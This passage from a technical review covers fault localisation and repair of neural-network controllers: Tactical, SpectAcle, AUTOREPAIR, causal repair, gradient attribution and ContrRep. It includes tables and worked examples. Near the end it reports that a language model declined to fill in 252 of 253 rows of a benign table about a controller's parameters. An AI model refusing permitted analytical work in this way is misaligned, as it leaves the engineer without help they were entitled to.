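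Whether the neuron counts as active depends heavily on the settings. With Δ = 1.5 seconds, the fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would satisfy the negative differential. With h = 0, the neuron would be active under all four definitions that use a threshold. If the violation had begun at second 1, only the first three readings would count, and the neuron would be inactive under all six definitions in the table.

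None of the eight definitions accounts for the neuron's effect on the control action. If a neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, even a very high output has almost no effect on the car. SpectAcle handles this case with its gradient term. Activation functions such as tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, cause another problem. An output of −0.9 can influence the next layer as much as an output of 0.9, but it will never exceed a positive threshold.

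### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues used the same four plants and six specifications as for SpectAcle, with two feed-forward controllers per plant, each with between 50 and 675 weights. Pairing each controller with its plant's specifications gives 12 combinations.

The Tactical experiments used much the same fault injection as the SpectAcle experiments, but with at most three faults per controller. A neuron counts as faulty if one of its incoming weights has changed. As in the SpectAcle experiments, only about a tenth of the weights produced a usable single fault, so the faults lie mostly in weights with a strong effect.

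| Faults | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for tuning | 111 | 355 | 250 | 716 |
| Controllers for testing | 421 | 1,395 | 972 | 2,788 |
| Total | 532 | 1,750 | 1,222 | 3,504 |

Lyu and colleagues used the 716 tuning controllers to choose h, Δ and k for each definition, and the other 2,788 for everything else. This is more careful than the SpectAcle experiments, which had no separate tuning set. The separation isn't complete, because the controllers with two or three faults recombine the same 532 single changes, so the same altered weight can appear in both sets. They also used the test controllers to pick the best definition and the best suspiciousness formula. Both problems are probably minor, because there were only a few options to choose from.

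The score is again the area under the curve of detection rate against list length, up to 20% of the neurons. The baseline chooses neurons at random but excludes the first hidden layer, which leaves 30 candidates in a network with three layers of 15 neurons. It scores about 0.10 throughout, which fits a longest list of about six of those 30.

### Results

This table gives each definition's average area over the 12 combinations (averages calculated from the published areas) and the number of combinations on which it came first:

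| Definition | Best setting | Average area | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive differential | Lowest h, Δ = 1.5 s | 0.21 | 7 |
| Instant activation | Lowest h | 0.20 | 2 |
| Monotonic increase | Δ = 0.5 s | 0.19 | 0 |
| Persistent activation | Lowest h, Δ = 0.5 s | 0.19 | 1 |
| Instant top-k | Smallest k | 0.18 | 1 |
| Negative differential | Lowest h, Δ = 0.5 s | 0.18 | 0 |
| Persistent top-k | Middle k, Δ = 1 s | 0.17 | 1 |
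| Monotonic decrease | Δ = 0.5 s | 0.17 | 0 |
| Random choice | – | 0.10 | 0 |

Every definition beats random choice overall, by a large margin in Lyu and colleagues' statistical tests. The definitions differ less from one another, but in the same tests positive differential beats each of the others by a medium margin.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a rising output is a good sign that a neuron is involved in a decision. They think monotonic increase does slightly worse because it is too strict. They also think a falling output marks the times when a neuron is losing influence. They attribute the poor result of persistent top-k to the fact that it can't tell the top k neurons apart. Yet persistent top-k did best on the smaller condenser controller, where its area of 0.33 was the highest in the whole experiment.

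An area of 0.21 is about twice what chance would give, but most faults are still missing from most lists. If the detection rate rises steadily with the length of the list, it reaches only 42% when the list includes a fifth of the neurons. The areas are averages over seven suspiciousness formulas, so an engineer who used only the best one would do somewhat better.

Lyu and colleagues compared test suites of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 tests, using positive differential and Tarantula. Each larger suite beat every smaller one, but the differences were small, even between 20 tests and 100. An engineer with a slow simulator could therefore start with a small suite.

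### When every neuron looks active

On the larger condenser controller, positive differential has an area of 0.0997, compared with 0.1009 for random choice. It does little better on the smaller cruise controller with the recovery rule, where its area is 0.11. According to the paper's text, random choice has the lowest area in all but two cases, where it is second and third lowest. In the published areas, however, random choice is fourth lowest of nine on the cruise controller and fifth lowest on the condenser controller.

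The condenser result is probably due to nearly all the neurons tying in the ranking. Instant activation, positive differential and negative differential all have the same area there, 0.0997. Such different definitions are unlikely to agree to four decimal places unless they produced the same ranking, and ties are the simplest explanation for that. The top-k definitions, which can't count a whole layer as active at the same moment, did better on this controller, with areas of about 0.17.

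The choice of threshold makes ties likely. Lyu and colleagues tried three values of the threshold h, at 0%, 5% and 10% of the way from the lowest neuron output in the tests to the highest. The 0% setting, where h is the lowest output that any neuron had at any time, worked best for every definition that uses a threshold.

The effect of using the lowest output as the threshold depends on the activation function, which the paper doesn't specify for these controllers. With ReLU, the lowest output is zero as soon as one neuron switches off. Instant activation then counts every neuron that ever switches on, and positive differential counts every neuron whose output ever rises, however slightly. With tanh, the lowest output could be −0.95. A neuron whose output never changes would then count as active under positive differential, because a rise of zero is more than −0.95. Almost every neuron would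 be active in almost every test, and Lyu and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties.

In a ReLU network, the best version of Tactical mostly finds neurons that activate in failing runs and stay off in passing ones. A badly tuned neuron could behave this way, but so could a well-tuned one that responds only to dangerous situations. Like SpectAcle, Tactical also has difficulty with inactive neurons, so it can't find one that a fault has switched off permanently.

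### Blaming neurons or blaming weights

A network with three hidden layers of 15 neurons has 450 weights between those layers, but only 30 neurons receive input through them. Six neurons are much easier to examine than 90 weights, since an engineer can plot each neuron's output over a failing run and compare it with the same neuron's output over a passing run. Tactical also needs no gradients, so it should take less time than SpectAcle once the simulations are done.

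The six neurons on the shorter list have 15 incoming weights each, so a repair tool that works on individual weights still has to search 90 of them, as many as on SpectAcle's longest list for a network of this size. If only one weight is badly wrong, a list of weights can identify it directly, while a list of neurons always includes the 14 harmless weights that feed the same neuron. Listing neurons makes more sense when all of a neuron's incoming weights are slightly wrong.

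A neuron's output also depends on the neurons before it, so the effect of a fault can spread. Suppose a bad weight makes one neuron's output jump from 0.5 to 5 shortly before each violation. The outputs of next-layer neurons connected to it by a positive weight will tend to rise too. Those neurons may then be active in the same tests as the faulty neuron and get the same score. Forward impact reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it measures each weight's share within its own neuron.

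The two methods' results are only loosely comparable. Neither experiment included the other method, the injected faults differ, and the Tactical areas are averages over seven formulas, whereas the SpectAcle areas come from its best formula. Still, the methods seem to perform poorly on different controllers. SpectAcle scored highest, 0.61, on the larger condenser controller, where positive differential was no better than chance. It scored lowest, 0.15, on the larger cruise controller with the recovery rule, where positive differential scored 0.21 and instant activation 0.26. Running both methods and comparing their lists might therefore find more faults than either alone, but neither paper tests this.

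Both methods also pool all the failing tests in a suite, whatever caused them. A 2021 study of image classifiers by Duran and others, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that localising several kinds of mistake together can give poorer results because the causes mask one another. The same could happen in a controller with two or three faults if each fault causes different tests to fail.

### Why the best formula for one method is the worst for the other

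The two papers share most of their authors and use the same plants, yet they disagree about which suspiciousness formula to use. Tarantula is the best for Tactical and the worst for SpectAcle. From best to worst, the formulas rank as follows:

| Place | Tactical | SpectAcle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarantula | Kulczynski2 |
| 2 | Jaccard | Ochiai |
| 3 | Ochiai | Jaccard |
| 4 | D*, exponent 2 | D*, exponent 3 |
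| 5 | Kulczynski2 | Tarantula |
| 6 | D*, exponent 3 | – |
| 7 | Op2 | – |

The SpectAcle experiments didn't include Op2 or an exponent of 2. Tarantula differs from every other formula by a medium margin in both experiments, so its change in rank is unlikely to be noise. Kulczynski2 leads Ochiai and Jaccard by a small margin in SpectAcle.

It doesn't take unusual data to reverse a ranking. Suppose a suite has 60 failing and 40 passing tests, and three neurons have these counts:

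| Neuron | Active in failing tests | Active in passing tests | Tarantula | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| B | 50 | 20 | 0.63 | **0.63** | 0.77 |
| C | 18 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Each formula ranks a different neuron first. Neuron A is active in every test, so its activity doesn't distinguish failing tests from passing ones. Tarantula ranks it last, but Kulczynski2 ranks it first because it is active in every failing test. Neuron C is active only in failing tests, so Tarantula gives it a perfect score even though it was inactive in 42 of the 60 failing tests.

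The order also depends on how often the controller fails. Kulczynski2, Jaccard and Ochiai all rank C above A when the share of failing tests in which C is active, here 30%, is larger than the share of all tests that fail. If only 20 of the 100 tests fail and C is active in six of them, Kulczynski2 gives C a score of 0.65 and A a score of 0.60.

In the Tactical paper, Lyu and colleagues note that Op2 depends almost entirely on the failing tests in which a neuron is active, while Tarantula and Jaccard also give some importance to the passing ones. They infer that a neuron's activity in passing tests matters in a neural network. In the SpectAcle paper, they suggest that Kulczynski2 does well because it gives failing tests more importance than Tarantula does. They think Ochiai and D* may give failing tests too much importance, and that Kulczynski2 gives them the right amount.

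These explanations are hard to combine into a general rule. One is that Tarantula benefits from taking passing tests into account, and the other is that it gives too little importance to failing ones. For ordinary software, the Tactical paper cites a study that lists Tarantula among the most effective formulas, while the SpectAcle paper cites reports of its low effectiveness.

The way the two methods count may explain the conflict, though neither paper tests this. Tactical's best settings make it easy for a neuron to count as active, so many neurons probably resemble A. A formula that rewards activity in failing tests would rank these neurons at the top, while Tarantula would score them only 0.5. This is consistent with Op2 coming last, since it rewards such neurons the most.

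SpectAcle could have the opposite problem. It counts thousands of moments for hundreds of weights, so some weights will enter the top k for an instant in a failing run and never in a passing one. Tarantula gives such a weight a perfect score of 1. Suppose another weight is in the top k for 80% of the time in failing runs and 20% in passing runs, and the two groups of runs count equally in total. Tarantula gives it only 0.8. Kulczynski2 ranks the two more sensibly, giving about 0.5 to the weight that appeared for an instant and 0.8 to the other.

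To test this, someone could apply all the formulas to the same faulty controllers under both methods of counting. Until then, Jaccard and Ochiai seem the safest choices, since both ranked in the top three each time.

### Later methods and replications

Searches of the web and of preprints up to November 2026 found no independent replication of Tactical or direct successor to it. They didn't cover every paper that cites Tactical, so either may exist. Lyu and colleagues have published the code and the faulty controllers for both of their methods, which a replication could reuse.

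Some newer methods address a similar problem. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) selects suspicious neurons with Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing credit among team members. A search then adjusts those neurons to correct the network's behaviour on one set of inputs and preserve it on another. Like DeepFault and Arachne, this method requires knowing which individual inputs lead to bad outputs.

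Other work deals with controllers in operation but doesn't rank weights or neurons. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) chooses which layer of a controller to adapt by estimating each layer's causal effect on how far the system strays from its intended path. The fault is in an actuator, such as a motor, and the network has to compensate. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes ReachECO, which changes a controller's behaviour only for small regions of its input, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious weights.

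A different approach is to have a large language model read the weights directly. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the 253 parameters of a network that steers a tractor. The network had been trained for a different tractor with faster steering, and the models had to adapt it to one that steered more slowly. Without any simulated tests, Fable succeeded only occasionally. With a budget of 25 simulated evaluations, each model repaired the network in a single session, and the resulting controllers steered the real tractor without human intervention.

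Oksanen cites a finding that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. This casts some doubt on the idea that nobody can tell which weights to change by looking at them, at least for small networks. Most of the controllers in the Tactical experiments fall between those two sizes.

However, the tractor study doesn't test fault localisation. Its network had no injected fault, so there was no list of faulty weights to check the models' choices against. One model edited the existing weights and the other replaced the network's design. Both worked, so a successful repair doesn't show which weights were faulty. The 3,504 faulty controllers from the Tactical experiments would allow a direct test, because a model could list the likely faulty weights before changing any.

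## Finding the wrong decisions before the wrong weights

SpectAcle and Tactical look for weights and neurons whose activity coincides with failure, but that activity may not have caused the failure. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who always wears a green jacket and fails several exams. Someone relying on statistics alone would blame the jacket. Testing that explanation means asking whether the student would have passed in different clothes. For a controller, the equivalent test is to change some of its decisions, run the system again and check whether the violation disappears.

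### Correcting the commands with AUTOREPAIR

Lyu and colleagues built AUTOREPAIR around such reruns. It works as follows:

1. It runs the system on many random inputs and checks each run against the STL specification.
2. For each unsafe run, it uses trace diagnostics to find when the violation episode starts and ends.
3. It searches for a patch, which is a stretch of replacement commands. The patch must start no later than the episode starts and end no later than the episode ends.
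4. It reruns the system with the patch. The network is in control until the patch begins and again after it ends.
5. If the new run still contains a violation, it repeats steps 2 to 4.
6. It adds the states and commands of the corrected run to the training data and retrains the network with its original training settings.

A patch consists of six numbers: its start, its end, and four command values that the tool joins with straight lines. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II improves a population of 40 candidate patches over ten generations by recombining and mutating them. It evaluates each candidate by simulation, so it doesn't need the plant's equations.

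Returning control to the network in step 4 makes the test realistic, because the rerun includes the network's reaction to the changed situation. Lyu and colleagues correct a whole stretch of commands because, they argue, banning a single action doesn't prevent the violation in a system that changes continuously. Their approach differs from shielding, a reinforcement learning technique that blocks unsafe actions one at a time.

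Lyu and colleagues tried three rules for picking a patch from the set that the search returns: the smallest margin of safety, the smallest change to the original commands, and a random choice among the patches that satisfy the specification. They tested each rule on two networks for each of three plants, using 10,000 random runs for retraining and 1,000 new ones for testing. These are the safety rates on the test runs:

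| Controller | Before repair | Smallest margin | Smallest change | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The best rule for each controller raised its safety rate by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points, but each rule lowered the rate for two of the six controllers. An engineer could still have used the retraining runs to choose the best rule for each one, because the rule that did best on those runs always did best on the test runs too. Some of the differences are too small to matter, because a tenth of a percentage point on tank 2 is a single run.

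Random choice did best on three of the six controllers, which counts against the idea that the smallest correction identifies the wrong decisions. Extra training alone might also account for part of the improvement, because Lyu and colleagues didn't retrain any network without the corrected runs.

The repairs had few side effects. With the smallest-margin rule, cruise 2 still travelled about as far and held its speed about as well as before. Fuel 2 became safer but regulated the air-to-fuel ratio less accurately.

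Correcting one unsafe run took between three and eleven minutes on average, or roughly 160 to 280 times as long as simulating it once. In Cruise 2, 1,800 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, and correcting them all took almost twelve days of computing time, which Lyu and colleagues could spread over several machines.

### When a decision counts as a cause

A patch shows that different commands would have been enough to prevent the violation, but it may also change commands that were harmless. The theory of actual causality has a condition meant to exclude those. Halpern and Pearl defined it for models in which variables determine one another through equations, and Lu and colleagues apply their definition to controllers. Let ψ be the outcome to explain, here the violation, and let u be a group of variables with the actual values v. Then u = v is an actual cause of ψ if three conditions hold:

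- AC1: u = v and ψ both occurred.
- AC2: there is a way to divide the remaining variables into two groups, u₁ and u₂, and there are alternative values v′ and v₁′, such that
  - (a) setting u to v′ and u₁ to v₁′ makes ψ false, and
  - (b) setting u₁ to v₁′ while u stays at v leaves ψ true, even if any of the variables in u₂ keep their actual values.
- AC3: no smaller part of u meets AC1 and AC2.

The group u₁ handles cases with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a car breaks its distance rule if the controller releases the brake at second 3 or at second 4, and the controller does both. Holding the brake at only one of those seconds wouldn't prevent the violation, so a simple "what if" test identifies neither release as a cause. When testing the first release, AC2 allows the second to change as well, as part of u₁. Without either release there is no violation, and restoring only the first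 brings the violation back, so the first release is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second is also a cause. Part (b) ensures that the change in u₁ isn't enough on its own to remove the violation.

AUTOREPAIR shows that a simulator can override the controller. In the SpectAcle paper, Lyu and colleagues saw such overrides as the difficulty with the counterfactual condition. The harder problem is the number of alternatives. If each of the 500 decisions in a 50-second drive could take one of 20 values, there would be 20⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of commands. A search can try only a tiny share of them, and AC3 requires further reruns to establish that no smaller change would be enough.

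### Turning the controller into a table

Lu and colleagues reduce the number of alternatives by changing the controller's rule instead of its individual decisions. They treat the network as a black box that maps each input to an output. If they change the output for an input, it changes every time that input comes up.

The example is the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car starts at rest in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right before step 110. Its engine can add at most 0.0015 to its velocity in one step, while the slope can take away up to 0.0025, so the car first has to climb the left-hand hill to gain momentum. A small trained network reads the position and velocity and outputs a force between −1 and 1. The car misses the deadline when the network drives it from the chosen starting point.

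To build the causal model, Lu and colleagues divide the range of positions into 18 intervals, the range of velocities into 14, and the force into 20. The position and velocity intervals form 252 input cells, and the controller becomes a table that assigns each cell one of the 20 force intervals. To choose the cell sizes, they start with large cells and halve them until every input cell fits a single force interval and the table fails the task just as the network does.

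To make the sizes of different changes comparable, the model represents the force for each input cell as 20 yes-or-no statements of the form "the force is in interval k or higher". With only four intervals, an output in interval 2 would read yes, yes, no, no. Moving it to interval 3 flips the third statement, and moving it to interval 4 flips the third and fourth. The smaller change therefore flips a subset of the statements that the larger one flips, and AC3 compares causes by this subset relation. For the mountain car, the model has 5,040 statements and one variable for the outcome, which a simulator computes from the statements.

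### Searching for a cause

The search has two stages. The first generates random tables until one of them satisfies the specification. If none does, it gives up after

N = (1/p − 1) z²

attempts, rounded up. Here p is a small share that the user chooses, and z depends on the confidence the user wants (1.96 for 95%). With p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, N is 3,838.

The second stage starts from the successful table and restores the original statements one at a time, keeping each restoration if the car still succeeds. The statements that still differ from the original at the end are the reported cause, and their new outputs are the repair.

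If the search succeeds, the changed table has met the specification in simulation. This result covers only one starting state and assumes an exact, deterministic model of the system. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired controller may fail from other starting states.

If the search fails, the user can conclude with the chosen confidence that at most a share p of all tables would have worked. This doesn't justify the abstract's stronger claim of high confidence that the component "did not cause the property violation". The mountain car has 20²⁵² possible tables, or about 10³²⁸, so a share of 0.1% could still include more than 10³²⁴ successful ones. Lu and colleagues make the same point in their discussion with smaller numbers. Random tables are also a poor sample of sensible controllers, because their outputs jump erratically between neighbouring cells.

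Unlike SpectAcle and Tactical, a successful search still shows that at least one controller could have met the specification from that starting state, so the plant and the specification don't make success impossible.

### The mountain car result

For the mountain car, the random search found three successful tables. After the second stage, the first differed from the original in 153 of the 252 cells. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network's outputs on these 153 cells are the actual cause of the failure. Restoring the statements one at a time took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours. A version based on binary search took 880 simulations and under an hour and a half. The car reached the target in time with each of the three repaired tables.

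A cause covering 61% of the controller's behaviour doesn't narrow the search much, and it can't be minimal. The car makes at most 110 decisions before the deadline, so the successful run uses at most 110 cells. Restoring the outputs of the other cells would leave that run unchanged. At least 43 of the 153 cells are therefore unnecessary, which contradicts AC3.

The repair probably includes unused cells because the second stage considers each statement only once. It may have to keep a change to one cell because the car passes through that cell at the time. Restoring another cell later can then send the car along a different route, but the search doesn't go back to the first cell. The proof that the result is minimal relies on the claim that the random search would have returned any smaller repair instead, but that search stops at the first success, whatever its size. Repeating the second stage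 until nothing more changes would remove at least the unused cells.

The search also leaves u₁ empty, so it would report the two brake releases as one joint cause, although each is a separate cause under the definition.

Scaling up is another problem. Dividing each of the cruise controllers' three inputs into 20 intervals would give the table 8,000 entries instead of 252. If the number of simulations grew in proportion, the second stage would need about 39,000. These would take around 15 hours at the 1.42 seconds per simulation that Lyu and colleagues report for cruise 1, not counting the random search.

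### Following the gradient back through the loop

AUTOREPAIR and causal repair find better decisions by trial and error. If the plant's equations are differentiable, estimating the effect of a small change takes less computation. One simulation and one backward calculation give the rate at which robustness changes with each weight.

Suppose the plant and the controller follow

x(t+1) = F(x(t), c(t)) and c(t) = π(x(t), w),

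where F describes the plant, π is the network and w is one of its weights. Let λ(t) be the rate at which the robustness ρ changes with the state x(t), if the controller reacts normally from then on. At the end of the run, λ(T) is the direct effect of the last state on ρ. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

λ(t) = ∂ρ/∂x(t) + λ(t+1) × [∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂c)(∂π/∂x)].

The first term is the direct effect of x(t) on the robustness. The expression in brackets is the effect of x(t) on the next state, through the plant and through the controller's reaction.

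A small change in w alters the command at time t by ∂π/∂w. This alters the next state by ∂F/∂c, which in turn alters the robustness by λ(t+1). Adding up the effects of all the decisions gives

dρ/dw = Σ λ(t+1) × ∂F/∂c × ∂π/∂w, for t from 0 to T − 1.

Each term corresponds to one decision, so the formula appears to divide the blame among them. With several states or commands, matrices replace the single derivatives in the formula.

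In a simple example, a plant's state doubles at every step without control input, following x(t+1) = 2x(t) + c(t). The controller outputs c(t) = −w x(t), where w = 0.8 is its only weight. The state starts at 1 and must stay at or below 1.5 through t = 3. The plant and controller together multiply the state by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 at each step, so it goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.728. The robustness is 1.5 − 1.728 = −0.228.

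Only x(3) determines the robustness, and raising it by a small amount lowers ρ by the same amount. The three decisions contribute as follows:

| Decision at t | State x(t) | Effect of w on the command | Effect of the command on x(3) | Contribution to dρ/dw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.44 | −1.44 | 1 | 1.44 |

The total is 3 × 1.2² = 4.32, the same as differentiating ρ = 1.5 − (2 − w)³ directly. The weight has less effect on the first command than on the last, but the first command has more time to affect the outcome, and here the two differences cancel exactly.

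The table shows what happens if the new weight applies to one decision and the controller then reacts with the old weight. Another approach is to raise w for the whole run, record how much each command changes, and multiply each change by its effect on x(3) with the later commands held fixed. The three contributions are 4.00, 0.80 and −0.48. They also add up to 4.32, but the first decision gets nearly all the blame. The last contribution is negative because stronger early commands leave a smaller state to correct, so the last command becomes weaker. Both approaches give the same derivative for the weight, but the blame for each decision depends on what is held fixed.

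### Training and testing with the gradient

Researchers already use this calculation to train controllers. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone present a tool called stlcg in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, an extended version of a 2020 workshop paper. The tool turns an STL formula into a chain of simple operations that standard deep-learning software can differentiate. Its running time grows at most quadratically with the length of the run. They demonstrate it on tasks such as planning a robot's path and predicting intentions.

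*Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes a training method that simulates complete runs, averages their robustness, and adjusts all the network's weights by backpropagation through time. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) also updates a controller's parameters using gradients of the robustness.

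The gradient can also help find failing tests. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, keep the weights fixed and change the system's input signal and starting state in the direction that lowers robustness. They tested this on a steam condenser with a recurrent controller and the same pressure rule as in the SpectAcle experiments. Starting from a constant input, the gradient search lowered the robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 but didn't find a violation. Combined with random sampling, it found a violation in each of 50 attempts, after an average of 87 simulations. Random sampling alone found none in 50 attempts of 600 simulations each.

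None of these works uses the gradient to rank suspect weights. Others may have done so, since training already computes a derivative for every weight. Without labels, Arachne has no loss to use, but robustness could replace it. An engineer could then compare each weight's gradient in failing and passing runs.

### Where the gradient misleads

The calculation needs a differentiable plant, and many industrial simulations aren't differentiable without extra work. In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023), the plant's behaviour switches abruptly when its state crosses a boundary, so the training method first has to make the switch differentiable. Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid needing the plant's equations by using Simulink to compute linear approximations along the run. Their method requires smooth activation functions such as tanh, and they leave ReLU for a possible extension.

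The "always" operator causes another problem because it takes the minimum over time, so the gradient comes from only one moment. Suppose the gap during a drive falls to 7 metres at second 10 and to 6.9 metres at second 40. Both moments break the ten-metre rule, but the gradient reflects only the gap at second 40.

Leung and colleagues offer smooth substitutes for the minimum. One of them replaces the smallest of the values r₁, r₂, … with

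−(1/β) log Σ exp(−β rᵢ),

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. In the worked case, the margins at the four moments are 0.5, 0.3, 0.06 and −0.228. With β = 10, the smooth robustness is −0.234 and its derivative is 4.20, close to the exact values. But the last moment still supplies 94% of the weighting. A smaller β would spread the gradient more evenly and make the robustness less accurate.

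Leung and colleagues also propose adding up the margins over time, which gives every moment a share of the gradient. However, the sum can be positive even when a run breaks the rule. In this run, which does break it, the four equally weighted margins add up to +0.632.

The gradient is also accurate only for very small changes from the current weights. In the worked case, it predicts that raising w by 0.228/4.32 = 0.053 would remove the violation. At w = 0.853, however, x(3) is still 1.51, and the weight needed is about 0.855. That error is harmless, but the gradient can also fail to identify a faulty weight. In the braking example, the controller either brakes fully or not at all, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes no command and the derivative is zero. A weight whose ReLU neuron stays off throughout the run also has a derivative of zero, even if it is faulty. SpectAcle and Tactical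 also have trouble with such weights.

Oksanen ran into a similar limit with the tractor controller. He asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in which direction each of the network's 253 parameters affected stability. Both declined to answer for the same five, which have no effect when the system is approximated around straight driving. If only one of the five is an output bias, the other four are weights that process the path's curvature, and these could matter a great deal on a bend. In a separate test, Astra declined to fill in 252 of the 253 rows of a table about individual parameters, on the grounds that nobody can judge locally how a single weight affects the closed loop.

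### From decisions to weights

Once an engineer has found the wrong decisions and knows what the controller should have done instead, each corrected command can serve as a label that gives the right output for a particular state. The engineer can then compute a loss for each inference, and so use methods designed for image classifiers. But the labels depend on which correction the engineer chose.

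The one-weight controller shows how much that can matter. There are two simple ways to bring x(3) down to exactly 1.5. One is to strengthen only the first command, from −0.8 to −0.958, and let the controller handle the rest. The other is to strengthen only the last command, from −1.152 to −1.38. Retraining then means finding the single value of w that best fits the three states and commands of the corrected run, by least squares:

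| Corrected command | Size of the correction | Weight after retraining | x(3) with the new weight | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.158 | 0.843 | 1.547 | −0.047 |
| Last | 0.228 | 0.873 | 1.432 | +0.068 |

Both corrected runs satisfy the requirement, but the controller still violates it after retraining on the smaller correction. A single weight can't reproduce one strong command and two ordinary ones, so the fit is a compromise between them. Real networks have more weights and can fit more complicated behaviour, but they must also fit both the corrected commands and the many unchanged ones in the training data. This may partly explain why AUTOREPAIR's results vary so much with the choice of patch.

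As in the braking example, knowing the right commands isn't enough to identify the wrong parameter, and neither is knowing the gradient. If the controller also has a bias, so that c(t) = −w x(t) + b with b = 0, the derivative of robustness is 4.32 with respect to the weight and −3.64 with respect to the bias. The larger derivative shows only that the weight has more influence on robustness. Either raising w to 0.855 or lowering b to −0.063 would remove the violation.

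In their work on causal repair, Lu and colleagues write that the parameters to repair should be those that caused the failure, but their experiment replaces the network with a corrected table and never changes its weights. To make the same correction in the network, an engineer would have to change its outputs in 153 cells and preserve them in the other 99, even though the same weights produce all of them. *SSBSE Summary of Search Based Repair of DNN Controllers* describes a repair method that starts with a list of faulty weights, which someone else has to supply.

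## Repair as a test of localisation

A list of suspect weights is useful if it helps an engineer repair the controller. In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present ContrRep, which searches for better values for the weights on such a list. They and their co-authors later gave it lists from SpectAcle and Tactical, and almost every controller they repaired then passed all its tests. In the SpectAcle paper, Lyu and colleagues conclude that the listed weights were responsible for the failures. That conclusion is doubtful, because a search can also remove a failure by changing weights that were not faulty.

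### How ContrRep searches for new values

ContrRep takes as input the plant and its controller, an STL specification, a suite with both passing and failing tests, and the list of suspect weights. Each suspect is one variable in the search, and all other weights stay fixed. A suspect can vary between half and twice its original value, so a weight of 0.8 can move between 0.4 and 1.6, and no weight can change sign.

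The score of a candidate repair is its safety rate on the test suite. Fixing one failing test and breaking one passing test cancel out, so the search will accept a repair that causes some new failures if it removes more old ones.

Like Arachne, ContrRep uses differential evolution, which needs neither labels nor derivatives. It keeps a population of candidates, each with a new value for every suspect weight. To improve a candidate, it adds a fraction of the difference between two others to a third, then mixes the result with the candidate. The new version replaces the candidate if it scores higher.

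The population has five candidates per suspect and goes through 50 generations. Ten suspects therefore require 50 × 50 = 2,500 candidates, and testing each one 100 times takes 250,000 simulations. An average suite took 312 seconds in the SpectAcle experiments, so running the suites one after another would take about nine days. A list of 90 suspects would take about 81 days. A short list therefore saves time, whether or not it contains the faulty weights.

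A faster version, ContrRepfast, uses robustness to skip simulations. It makes two assumptions:

- If a candidate can't fix a mild failure, it can't fix the more severe ones either.
- If a candidate preserves a narrow pass, it also preserves the more comfortable ones.

Suppose the original controller fails four tests, with robustness −0.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −3, and passes six, the two narrowest with robustness 0.1 and 0.6. A candidate repair fixes the failures at −0.2 and −0.9 but not the one at −1.5, so ContrRepfast counts the test at −3 as a failure without simulating it. Among the tests that originally passed, the one at 0.1 now fails and the one at 0.6 still passes, so ContrRepfast counts the remaining four as passes. The estimated safety rate is (2 + 5)/10 = 70%, after five simulations instead of ten.

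In the experiments, ContrRepfast reduced the number of simulations by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3. Lyu and colleagues describe seven of the 12 reductions as an order of magnitude, but the published counts don't support that. The average safety rate after repair was lower than with the full method in 11 of the 12 settings. One risk is that a candidate repair keeps a narrowly passing test passing but breaks other tests that ContrRepfast never runs. In one setting, its repairs broke 20% of the tests that had passed before, compared with 2% for the full method.

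### Results when the faults are known

Lyu and colleagues tested ContrRep on two cruise controllers and two fuel controllers, each of which originally passed all 100 of its tests. They chose ten weights at random in each controller and drew new values from the network's original range until the safety rate fell below 60%.

They wanted to test repair separately from localisation, so they wrote the lists of suspects themselves. One list had only the ten faulty weights, and the others added two or four innocent ones. These are the average safety rates over ten searches with the full method:

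| Controller | Before repair | Ten faulty weights | Two innocent weights added | Four innocent weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 450 weights | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise, 1,800 weights | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel, 450 weights | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel, 675 weights | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

ContrRep improved every controller, but no average reached 100%, even with a perfect list of faulty weights. Adding four non-faulty weights to the list raised the result by about 11 percentage points for both 450-weight controllers, but lowered it by 7 points for the larger cruise controller and 13 for the larger fuel controller. A more accurate list doesn't reliably lead to a better repair, so repair quality is an unreliable way to judge a list.

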